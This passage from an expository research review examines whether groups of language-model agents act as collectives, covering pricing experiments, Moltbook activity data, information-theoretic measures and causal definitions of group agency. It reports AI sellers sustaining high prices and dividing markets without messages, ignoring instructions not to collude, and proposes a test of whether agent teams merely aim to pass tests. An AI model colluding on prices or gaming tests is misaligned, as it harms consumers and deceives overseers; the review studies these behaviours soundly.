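Sellers running on copies of one model did not always collude, as the DeepSeek sellers mostly competed with each other. Collusion also didn't require copies, since the highest score came from a mixture of models. The GPT sellers scored below zero because they charged so much that customers stopped buying. Mixed markets as a whole did not differ significantly from uniform ones. None of the seven mixtures differed significantly from its parts once Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, so we shouldn't read much into their exact order.

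Much of the pattern comes from individual habits. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at 3.00, and every Claude seller at 2.50. They cut prices for about 30 periods and then largely stopped reacting. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their own price only 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%. High prices lasted partly because few sellers kept trying to undercut, and sellers rarely punished those that did. This differs from the usual account of collusion, in which high prices last because sellers punish anyone who undercuts, as Calvano's programs did.

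In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices stayed at 3.00, where each firm earned less than half what it would have under competition. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. A group pursuing joint profit would have lowered its prices, so these markets are evidence against inferring a shared goal from high prices.

### The same model with different information

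In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that prices depended heavily on what sellers knew about each other, so habit isn't the whole explanation. Agents that set a price every period and saw the full price history kept prices high, even when the cheapest seller won every customer. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 periods ended up charging close to cost. Consumers kept 15% of the available benefit in the first case and 95% in the second.

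The two set-ups differ in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues also changed one feature at a time, in a market where the firms' products differ. Having the agents output a range of probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price index, as did summarizing the history. Each average comes from five runs, and individual runs varied widely, but the results suggest that high prices depend partly on what each seller can see of the other, which an auditor who examined only the model and its prompt would miss.

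*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that high prices are harder to sustain when some sellers are less patient than others, because a less patient seller has more to gain from undercutting now.

Using models from different companies does not remove shared training data, since those models still make many of the same mistakes. Programs that never learned from human text are a better comparison. Bichler and colleagues ran seven such learning algorithms against each other, and most pairs ended with prices near cost, but two copies of one algorithm, UCB, kept prices close to the maximum. High prices can therefore arise without training on human text, though that training may still explain why language models reach them so quickly.

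Instructions seem to have a limited effect on whether agents collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models divided up a market by specializing in different products, without exchanging messages. In a later version of that market, Lee reports, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs from the same company. Outside enforcement reduced collusion, but telling the agents not to collude did not.

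### What researchers counted on Moltbook

On Moltbook, the site in test case (d), researchers can observe agents that no experimenter set up. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected nearly 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents, from the site's launch in January to early October 2026. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell by more than 90%.

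In some respects, overall activity on Moltbook looks like that on Reddit, which has a similar design but human users. On both sites, a few posts attract a huge number of comments while most attract hardly any, and comments arrive more slowly as a post gets older. However, a Moltbook post with ten times as many comments as another has only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit upvotes grow in proportion to comments. Nobody told the agents to produce these patterns, so they count as emergent. But they are weak evidence about whether agents influence one another, because a feed that ranks posts by score can make popular posts more popular, whatever the readers are like.

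The agents' conversations involve little real exchange. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 40 days and reports that only 3.3% of the links between commenters and post authors went both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. More than 91% of post authors never returned to their own threads. A classifier found no argumentative connection between about 65% of comments and the posts they replied to. Many of these agents would probably fail Huhns and Singh's test, because they would post much the same things if the others weren't there.

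Other researchers see more influence. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, conclude from records of 148,000 agents that they respond strongly to social rewards and adopt the norms of the communities they post in. *MoltGraph* (2026) finds that some comments set off rapid bursts of activity by other agents. The conclusion about norms is hard to reconcile with Zerhoudi and colleagues' finding that 92.5% of communities with at least ten posts covered nearly every topic. Perhaps agents copy a community's style but ignore its subject.

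### The checklist and the owner's file

Agents on Moltbook can also change together without influencing each other, because they read the same instructions. After joining the site, an agent regularly fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server (every 30 minutes since February) and carries it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old versions of the site's instruction files and compared activity before and after six changes. When new limits for newcomers took effect on 8 February, an agent's average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. Posts fell by 48% after the checklist was redesigned around 1 March. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became a step on the checklist. The study had no control group, and activity on the site was changing anyway, so the effect sizes are approximate. Still, much of the apparent group behavior evidently comes from thousands of agents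 following the same file.

Each owner adds more instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which people set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits, and compares the result to a programmable persona. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), earlier research found that the personality file affects an agent's behavior more than feedback from other agents does.

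### How much came from people?

People could post on Moltbook, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as having no human users in the loop. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that a security hole let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart, an AI safety researcher, found that several of the most famous screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist.

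Li also tried to measure human prompting from the timing of posts. An agent that acts on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while prompting by a person will make the intervals less regular. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their mean. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had a ratio below 0.5, which Li classified as autonomous, and 54.8% had a ratio above 1, which Li classified as under human influence.

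The test probably undercounts autonomous agents. An agent wakes on schedule but decides each time whether to post. If it posts at random on one wake-up in ten, the ratio is √(1 − 0.1), or about 0.95, which is almost at the threshold for human influence even without any human intervention. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. Moltbook also changed the schedule from every few hours to every 30 minutes in the middle of Li's two weeks, which would make even an agent that followed the schedule exactly look irregular.

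Li used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to renew their agents' credentials, to check the method. But Li's account is inconsistent about which agents came back first. In one passage it is the agents under human influence, and in another it is the scheduled agents.

This weakens Li's best-known finding, that none of six viral episodes began with a clearly autonomous agent. The episodes included claims of consciousness and a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Li could use timing data to classify the first author in only four of the six. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, four authors picked at random would include no autonomous agent about half the time. The finding has better support in a fifth episode, the habit of writing about "my human", because that phrase appears in the site's instructions. Li leaves open the origin of the secret-language posts, which would include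 the Moltspeak thread.

*The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that activity peaks during business hours in North America and Europe, which it cites as another sign of human involvement. The pattern may arise partly because the agents run on computers that their owners switch off at night.

The number of people involved is uncertain. The security firm Wiz found about 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, while Zerhoudi and colleagues found that almost every linked owner account had exactly one agent. These findings can both be right, because Wiz counted every registration and only about 12% of registered agents ever posted or commented. Raw activity counts can also be misleading, since four accounts, probably under common control, wrote 32% of the comments in Li's data, nearly all on one day.

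### Designs that can separate the explanations

Each rival explanation calls for a different comparison.

| Possible cause | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Shared training data | Programs that never learned from human text, or made-up names that the training data can't favor |
| Copies of one model | Groups that mix models, alongside uniform groups of each |
| Instructions | The same group with one part of the prompt or information changed |
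| Human operators | Agents that people can't reach during the run, or a complete log of what people typed |

These comparisons can rule out causes, but they don't directly show that one agent changed another. To show that, researchers have to change the messages agents receive. In a laboratory, they could give each agent messages recorded from a different group. If the pattern still appears, the live exchange wasn't needed to produce it.

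A public site could randomize what its agents see. Muchnik and colleagues ran a similar experiment on people in 2013 and found that giving a comment one upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. Moltbook could show a post to a random half of its agents and compare what the two halves write afterwards. Training data, models, checklists and owners would be the same on average in both halves, so any difference beyond chance would come from the post. The comparison would somewhat understate the post's influence, since agents that had seen it could pass its contents on to agents that hadn't.

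## How can one measure whether a group does more than its members separately?

A group can get better results than its members without the members affecting one another, as when five agents answer a question separately and a program counts their votes. Even careful performance comparisons therefore answer only part of the question. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), for example, compares a group with the same agents working separately on the same token budget. Information theory can measure how much more we learn from a record of the agents' actions by looking at the agents together than by looking at each one alone.

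### Mutual information

Suppose a company's software places an order only if two agents, A and B, both approve it. Each approves half of all orders, independently of the other, so a quarter of the orders go through. The entropy of the outcome Y is a measure of how uncertain it is beforehand:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the probability of each possible outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The order has 0.811 bits, because its outcome is easier to guess.

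The mutual information between X and Y is the average amount by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains. If A rejects the order, it certainly fails. If A approves, the outcome depends on B and has 1 bit of entropy. On average 0.5 bits remain, so A's decision carries 0.311 bits of information about the outcome, and so does B's. The two decisions together determine the outcome and carry all 0.811 bits, which is more than the sum of what each carries alone.

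### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to split up what several sources reveal about an outcome. For two sources,

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. If two agents always do the same thing, all the information they provide is redundant. In the example of the two coin tosses, all the information is synergistic.

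Mutual information alone doesn't determine the four parts, so researchers have to add a rule for one of them. A common rule sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the two sources' mutual informations. In the order example, this gives 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, apply a different rule to the same case. They count as synergy only what someone could disclose about the outcome without revealing either agent's decision, for example by saying whether the two decisions match. This gives 0.311 bits of synergy instead of 0.5. A better rule may not resolve the disagreement, because *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) proves that some of the properties researchers want in a rule are incompatible.

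Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behavior emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. The word usually describes a group pattern that nobody asked for. Once one of Ashery and colleagues' groups has settled on the letter M, every agent chooses M every time. This convention is emergent in the usual sense but not in Riedl and Rosas's, because choices that never vary carry no information.

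### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looks for synergy in groups of language models that play a guessing game. Each of ten agents proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, an agent sees only its own past guesses and whether the group's total was too high or too low. The agents don't know how many of them there are and can't send messages.

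The prompts recommend halving the remaining range each time. If all ten agents do that, they fail on most targets. Suppose the target is 123. If every agent says 12, the total is 120, which is too low, and if every agent says 13, it is 130, which is too high. The group can go back and forth between these totals forever. To reach 123, the agents must give different numbers, such as seven saying 12 and three saying 13, even though they all get the same feedback. Groups of people manage this by developing complementary roles.

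Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts:

- **Plain:** the agent gets the rules and the history of the game.
- **Personas:** each agent also gets a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- **Personas and reasoning about others:** the agent is also told to think about what the others might guess, consider what roles they are playing, and adapt its guess to complement theirs.

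### Telling coordination from coincidence

Riedl's measures relate the guesses in one round to what happens in the next. They classify each agent's deviation from an equal share of the target as high or low. For each pair of agents, Riedl computed the synergistic information that their current guesses carry about their next two guesses, then took the median over all pairs.

Another measure uses the group's error V, which is the total minus the target:

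I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next),

where Xₖ is agent k's guess and the sum covers all the agents. The score is positive if the current group error predicts the next one better than the agents' separate contributions do when added up. It can miss coordination, because it subtracts overlapping information once for every agent that carries it. If ten agents swing between high and low in lockstep, each one alone predicts the next error perfectly, and the score is 1 − 10 = −9 bits. A further measure takes three agents at a time and asks how well they jointly predict the group's next error, and whether they do so better than the best pair among them.

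Short records contain accidental patterns, so a score may be positive by chance. Riedl therefore compared each record with shuffled versions of itself. One shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the group's total the same but removes any stable roles. Another rearranges blocks of rounds, which disrupts how the agents respond to each other over time. A separate check subtracts the guesses that agents would make if they only halved the range.

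The pair measure can show synergy between agents that ignore each other, and swapping guesses doesn't fix this. Suppose two such agents each repeat their last choice. Their current choices carry 2 bits about their next choices, 1 bit from each agent, and none of it should count as synergy. But Riedl's main rule for redundancy compares how much information each source gives without checking whether it is the same information. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) discusses this criticism. The rule counts 1 bit as redundant and none as unique, which leaves 1 bit as synergy. Swapping the agents' guesses destroys this pattern too, so the real record still stands out by comparison. Subtracting the range-halving guesses seems a better safeguard, since agents that only halve the range have habits but don't coordinate.

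### What the groups did

On the pair measure, 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the reasoning prompt scored significantly above their shuffled records. On the group-error measure, only 3.5% of all groups did, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, although the typical score was slightly above its shuffled comparison with all three prompts. The group-error measure therefore provides evidence of a small shift across hundreds of groups, but little evidence about any single group.

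The measure that takes three agents at a time distinguished the prompts more clearly. With the first two prompts, three agents together provided no detectable information about the group's next error. With the reasoning prompt, they clearly provided some (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴), though no more than the best pair did. Agents also developed more stable individual habits with personas, and even more stable ones with the reasoning prompt. Riedl concludes that the reasoning prompt turns a collection of agents into an integrated, goal-directed unit. But that prompt had asked the agents to complement one another, so their coordination isn't emergent in the usual sense.

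Success rates did not differ significantly among the three prompts. Groups with more synergy or more redundancy did not generally do better, but each was more useful when the other was also high (p = 0.014). Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs both a shared direction and complementary roles. The estimated effect of the reasoning prompt on success through increased synergy narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

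Some of these results depend heavily on the method. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories instead of two and subtracted the range-halving guesses, only groups with the reasoning prompt showed synergy on the pair measure. When Riedl instead subtracted a simple trend over time, only groups with the other two prompts showed it. The first comparison is stricter and probably more trustworthy, but the complete reversal is a reason for caution.

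Riedl repeated the game with four other models. The table gives the share of groups that found the number.

| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and reasoning about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Groups with personas succeeded more often for all four models, but adding the reasoning instruction improved on personas alone only for Llama-3.1-70B, and the gain was slight. With Llama-3.1-8B, agents had distinct habits in at least 80% of groups, yet most groups failed, so differences among agents are of little use unless they complement one another. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in circles. An agent that learns that 8 was too low and 9 too high sees a contradiction if it assumes the other agents' guesses stay the same. Riedl had to tell the Qwen3 agents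 to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

### How well a system's past predicts its future

Riedl's measures take the members of the group as given. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, wanted a way to find individuals in nature without relying on membranes or other visible boundaries. They divide the world into a system S and its environment E, and treat S as an individual to the degree that it carries information from its past into its future. They define three quantities:

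- **A\* = I(S next; S now)** is how much the system's present state reveals about its next one. It is high for organisms that are well adapted to their surroundings.
- **A = I(S next; S now | E now)** is what the system's state adds for someone who already knows the environment. It picks out what Krakauer and colleagues call colonial individuals, such as microbes that regulate themselves through constant interaction with their surroundings.
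- **nC = I(S next; E now | S now)** is what the environment adds for someone who already knows the system. It is high for a vortex in a fluid, which owes its structure to conditions outside it.

Suppose an agent's next action depends only on whether a bit in its notes matches a bit in an incoming message, and both bits are random. Its notes alone don't predict the action, so A\* is 0. Once the message is known, the notes determine the action, so A is 1 bit.

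To find an individual's boundary, one moves things from the environment into the system and checks whether prediction improves. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that n parts can be divided in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is just over a million for 20 agents. A more serious problem is that A\* and A never decrease as the system grows, so the largest system always scores at least as high as any other. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the 2020 paper, suggested stopping when additions no longer improve prediction. The 2020 paper acknowledges that a precise boundary requires a penalty for size, but doesn't propose one.

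*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies a stricter rule to groups of species. A group counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything else makes the prediction worse. Species in an ecosystem have no common plan, so an individual needn't have a goal. It needn't be alive either. For example, a counter that cycles through 1,024 states predicts its next state perfectly and has an A\* of 10 bits.

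Copies pose a further difficulty when many agents run from one model. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) observes that two exact copies contain the same information, so that information cannot be used to tell them apart. It proposes intervening on the copies and using the effects to measure how separate they are. Two copies of Claude with identical contexts would then count as separate if a change to one had no effect on the other.

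### What a system loses when someone cuts it in two

Integrated information is a measure of how much worse a system predicts its own future when one treats its parts separately. Neuroscientists devised it as a measure of consciousness, but Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Information as a Common Signature of Dynamical and Information-Processing Complexity*, use the mathematics without that claim. For a system X split into parts M₁ and M₂, the loss is

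φ = I(X before; X now) − I(M₁ before; M₁ now) − I(M₂ before; M₂ now).

One calculates φ for every way of splitting the system in two and finds the split that loses the least information, adjusting for very unequal parts. The loss at that split is the system's integrated information, Φ. If two agents each repeat their own last bit, Φ is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. If each copies the other's last bit, neither predicts its own future, and Φ is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. Two agents in lockstep get 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because the formula subtracts their shared information twice. Mediano and colleagues add the redundant part back, which raises the score to 0.

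Because Φ is determined by the weakest split, twenty closely linked agents form a unit with a high Φ, but adding an agent unconnected to them lowers the score for all twenty-one to about zero. Larger systems therefore do not always score higher.

Versions of the measure give different results for one-way influence. If agent B copies A's random bits and A ignores B, the formula above gives 1 bit. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), a system has to affect itself as a whole, and it fails if even one way of splitting it makes no difference to its causes or its effects. *A macro agent and its actions* (2020), which uses a related version, states that parts with only one-way connections have zero integrated information.

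The measure, Φ, also depends on the time scale. Engel and Malone (2017), in *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction*, applied it to 68 groups of four people who worked on puzzles and other tasks. They recorded only who was communicating at each moment. For groups that met in person, average Φ peaked at a delay of about two seconds, roughly the time it takes to hear someone and respond, so they used that delay. Groups with higher Φ did better on the tasks, with a correlation of 0.40 in person and 0.35 by text chat. They also found that Φ for samples of computers on an internet backbone rose over six years. A rising Φ doesn't show that an agent is forming, since few people would call that traffic an agent.

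### How much data the measures need

The number of terms in the decomposition grows so fast that a full calculation is impractical for six or more sources, according to Riedl and Rosas. Riedl therefore worked with pairs and triples, which can miss coordination that involves more agents. Even a measure that needs no decomposition requires a long record. Ten agents, each with two possible states, have 1,024 joint states and more than a million possible steps from one joint state to the next, but each round of a game adds only one step to the record. Sparse data make accidental patterns look like information, which inflates the estimates.

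Correcting for this with shuffled records is harder when agents change their behavior over time. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that learn by trial and error. Riedl and Rosas also warn that synergy in a record doesn't establish cause, and that doing so requires an experiment.

### The four test cases

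None of these studies measured the four test cases, but the definitions suggest what they would find.

**A model and a search service (a)** would show high synergy. Chu and Shen's manual of 64 yes-or-no entries works as a miniature search index. If the entries are random and each error code is equally likely, the code alone carries no information about the answer, and the manual alone carries about 0.01 bits. The other 0.99 bits are synergistic, meaning they come only from combining the code and the manual. By this measure an ordinary lookup does far more than its parts do separately, although the model and the service fail Huhns and Singh's test. Integrated information depends on what counts as the service's state. If the state is only the index, influence runs one way, and the stricter versions of the measure give zero. If it includes the query in progress, influence briefly runs both ways.

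**A lead agent and its sub-agents (b)** would probably score high on all the measures if they actually use each other's work. The natural unit would include their shared folder, because what the agents do next depends on its contents. A sub-agent with an unrelated job would fall outside the unit, even though it has the same owner and lead agent.

**The agents on Moltbook (d)** would have a Φ near zero as a group. Most agents that post never return to their own threads, so cutting many of them off would lose almost nothing. The checklist they all fetch would count as influence from the environment. Small sets of agents that answer each other regularly might still have a high Φ.

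**The purchasing agent and the sales agent (c)** would be well integrated while they negotiate, because each offer depends on the other side's last one, and not at all once they stop. Either company could estimate this from the messages alone using transfer entropy, which measures how much one party's past improves predictions of the other's next move, beyond what the other's own past provides. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) adapts transfer entropy to text, using language models to measure how meaning passes between speakers, and detects when one influences the other more. The two agents would score high even though they have opposing goals on price, so high synergy or integration is evidence of interdependence but not of a common goal, which requires a test based on goals.

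## When does it help to treat a group as one agent with a goal?

To find out whether a group has a goal, one can assume that it does and check whether this assumption helps predict its behavior. Measures of synergy and integration can't show whether a group has a goal.

### Dennett's three stances

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the system's material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that the system works as its maker intended, so we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to satisfy those desires. Almost nobody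 could predict a chess computer's moves from its circuits, but a decent player can predict that it won't take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook.

The intentional stance is useful partly because it leaves out details that make no difference. Dennett imagines a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. The broker could place the order with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, or another broker could place it, and the market would react the same way. Similarly, if any of five sub-agents could fix a bug, someone who knows the team's goal is a working program may be able to predict that one of them will fix it, without knowing which.

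Dennett also argues that the stance doesn't make everything an agent. A lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. But Dennett says the stance adds nothing here, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and invented the beliefs and desires to match. On this view, people are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it predicts is an objective fact.

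### Would it act differently if the consequences changed?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions affected the world differently. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock behaves just as it would if it wanted to stop the water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit, by contrast, would probably change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

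Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%,

compared with 30% if it heads left. Now suppose someone puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse learns of this from repeated trials. A mouse that wants cheese will start to head left. It will also head left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way three-quarters of the time.

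A further experiment can show whether the mouse cares where it ends up or only wants the cheese. If its chance of getting cheese no longer depends on its position, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese. The same method could show whether a team of programming agents wants a working program or only wants to pass the tests. The tester would tell the team that the customer no longer looks at the test results, then see whether the team still tries to pass the tests.

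Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on what one includes in it. If a heater starts to cool the room instead of warming it, an existing thermostat will not adapt. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process adapts when actions have different consequences, but the finished program generally does not. A language model's weights are also fixed after training, but one can tell it about changed consequences in its prompt, much as one can tell a person. A system built on a language model therefore presumably counts as an agent even without its training process.

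*Avalon-M1* (2026) trains organizations of language-model agents on a collective reward, without working out how much credit each agent deserves. A different reward would presumably have produced a different organization, so the organization and its training together look like one agent. This doesn't show that the finished organization would still pursue the reward in new circumstances, and *Avalon-M1* stresses that it is important to learn how such shared objectives generalize.

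Kenton and colleagues' procedure also counts agents, by grouping decisions that respond to the same goal. It miscounts when separate agents share a goal. In one example, a robot helps a person get what the person wants, and the procedure merges the two into one agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as a mistake, which arises because the example breaks one of the procedure's assumptions. To apply their test to groups, we need a separate account of when it is right to merge the members.

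### A simple model that survives interventions

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats a group as one agent if we can replace a detailed model of its members with a simpler model that has one rational decision-maker, and both models predict the same effects of interventions. The simpler model is then a causal abstraction of the detailed one.

The detailed model has one layer for events, such as the votes citizens cast and the amount their country pollutes, and another for the rules behind those events, such as how each citizen decides to vote. One rule can depend on another. For example, citizens may vote differently if pollution becomes more harmful.

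Jørgensen and colleagues call a part of the model an agent if its rule is a rational response to some utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. Their main standard of rationality is the best response. If c stands for all the other rules, the agent's own rule s must maximize

E[U | s, c],

the utility it can expect given those other rules. The same U has to work for every c, so a goal that explains one choice may fail once the circumstances change.

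An agent that is indifferent to everything meets this standard whatever it does, because all its options are equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore add a non-triviality condition, which excludes Dennett's lectern by requiring the agent to behave differently under at least two settings of the other rules.

They then connect the detailed model to the simple one with two kinds of mapping. A value mapping, τ, translates outcomes, and an intervention mapping, ω, translates changes to the rules. For example, ω might translate a tax on certain citizens into a change in their country's utility function. For every intervention y that the mapping covers, the two models must agree:

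distribution of τ(outcomes) after y in the detailed model = distribution of outcomes after ω(y) in the simple model.

They must also agree when nobody intervenes. If the detailed model has several stable outcomes, the simple model must have the corresponding ones.

### A goal that neither part has

In reinforcement learning, an actor-critic system has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is to choose the action with the highest prediction, and the critic's only goal is to predict accurately. Neither has the reward itself as its goal, yet the system as a whole seems to pursue it. Kenton and colleagues report a related puzzle raised by the researcher Paul Christiano, in which a plausible diagram that treats only the critic as an agent implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, although it clearly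 is.

Suppose the actor can go left or right. Going right leads to a lit room 80% of the time and a dark room otherwise, while going left leads to the lit room 30% of the time. The lit room gives a reward 90% of the time and the dark room 10%. An accurate critic predicts 0.74 for right and 0.34 for left, so the actor goes right. If someone swaps the rewards of the two rooms, the critic's predictions become 0.26 for right and 0.66 for left, and the actor goes left. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices.

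Kenton and colleagues suggested the one-agent model but didn't show why it was valid. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the models agree for every set of probabilities in a version with one step, two actions and two states. The combined system therefore counts as an agent whose goal is the reward.

The proof assumes that the critic always adapts and predicts perfectly, which real critics do only approximately. The one-agent model also has no part that corresponds to the critic, so predicting what happens if someone tampers with the critic's predictions requires the detailed model.

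### A theorem that rules groups out

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if its members' rules never change in response to anything. Such a group always behaves the same way in a given situation, and because the two models have to match, the single agent in the simple model must do so too. A hundred ordinary thermostats, for example, can't together form a non-trivial agent in this sense.

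The theorem requires that each setting of the simple model can result from some intervention in the detailed one. The simple model must also distinguish between situations that the group responds to differently. Suppose several programs always grant small refunds and refuse large ones. If the simple model records only that a customer asked for a refund, and not the amount, a rise in small requests will make the group look more generous, although no program has changed its rule.

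Whether the theorem applies to language models depends on whether the modeler treats the prompt as an input or as part of the rule. If the prompt is an input, the rule is the fixed weights, and the theorem would seem to exclude every group of such models from counting as an agent. If the prompt helps to set the rule, a model that changes its plans after reading about new consequences does respond to them, and the theorem no longer applies. The second choice seems more sensible, because the first would miss the kind of adaptation we want to detect. But it means that the theorem will rarely exclude a group of language models. The converse of the theorem doesn't hold, so a group whose members respond to changes isn't necessarily an agent.

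### Why a shared goal isn't enough

In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, two agents have the same utility function. For instance, two sub-agents might each have to choose between an old and a new data format. The result is worth 2 if both choose the new format, 1 if both choose the old, and 0 if they differ.

A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new format. But if both sub-agents currently use the old one, they may keep using it, because neither can improve the result by switching alone. The detailed model therefore has two stable outcomes, while the simple model has only one. So under best-response rationality, the pair doesn't count as one agent, even though both sub-agents have the same goal.

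If each sub-agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose the new format, and the one-agent model fits. A lead agent could have the same effect by telling them which format to use. So whether a team counts as one agent may depend on how its members reason about each other and on who can decide for all of them.

### Two countries that vote on pollution

For their main example, Jørgensen and colleagues model countries whose citizens vote on how much to pollute. If a country is an agent, it has the utility function

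U = Aq − Bq² − DQ²,

where q is its own pollution and Q is the total for all countries. Aq is the benefit of polluting, Bq² reduces that benefit as q rises, and DQ² is the harm from the total. A country that takes the others' pollution as given will choose

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q.

Adding this up over all countries gives

Q = ½ × (sum of A/B) ÷ (1 + sum of D/B).

Suppose there are two countries, North and South. A/B is 10 for North and 6 for South, and D/B is 0.5 for both. Total pollution is then 8 ÷ 2 = 4, of which North produces 5 − 2 = 3 and South 3 − 2 = 1.

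Now suppose a tax makes pollution less attractive in North and lowers North's A/B from 10 to 8. The total falls to 3.5, with 2.25 from North and 1.25 from South. South pollutes more, although its own A/B is unchanged, because an extra unit does less harm when the total is lower. North's cut of 0.75 therefore reduces the total by only 0.5.

Would real votes move this way? South's citizens might vote to stay at 1, or might follow North's example and pollute less. Either result would contradict the one-agent model, even if it had matched the votes before the tax exactly. It depends partly on the voting rule, and Jørgensen and colleagues compare three:

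- **Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG):** citizens report their preferences, and payments give them a reason to be honest. The country then chooses the level that maximizes the sum of its citizens' utilities.
- **Median voting:** the middle vote wins.
- **Random dictator:** a randomly chosen citizen decides for the country.

VCG fits the one-agent model exactly, because adding up the citizens' utility functions gives another function of the same form. If North has three citizens whose values of A are 2, 3 and 5, and whose values of B add up to 1, the country's A/B is 10. A tax that lowers the 5 to 3 reduces the country's A/B to 8.

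Under median voting, the same tax might have no effect. If the three citizens differ only in A, the one with a value of 3 casts the middle vote both before and after the tax. North could still count as an agent, but this tax would have to map to no change in North's A/B.

### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total and between 99 and 412 in each. Their interventions lowered citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as taxes or campaigns might. They estimated each country's D/B, then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to predict each country's A/B from the changes in citizens' preferences, and tested it on 500 more interventions. The table shows the average error in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. The baseline predicts that pollution stays at its level from before the intervention.

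| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error of the one-agent models | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

The VCG result mainly confirms that the method works, since the mathematics already guaranteed a good fit. The median result is more interesting, because a country voting this way was not guaranteed to look like an agent with this kind of utility function. With random dictators, treating countries as agents gave slightly worse predictions than assuming that nothing would change, even though the researchers made the task easier by using the average of the citizens' own D/B values instead of estimating the figure from the votes.

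### Any behavior fits some goal

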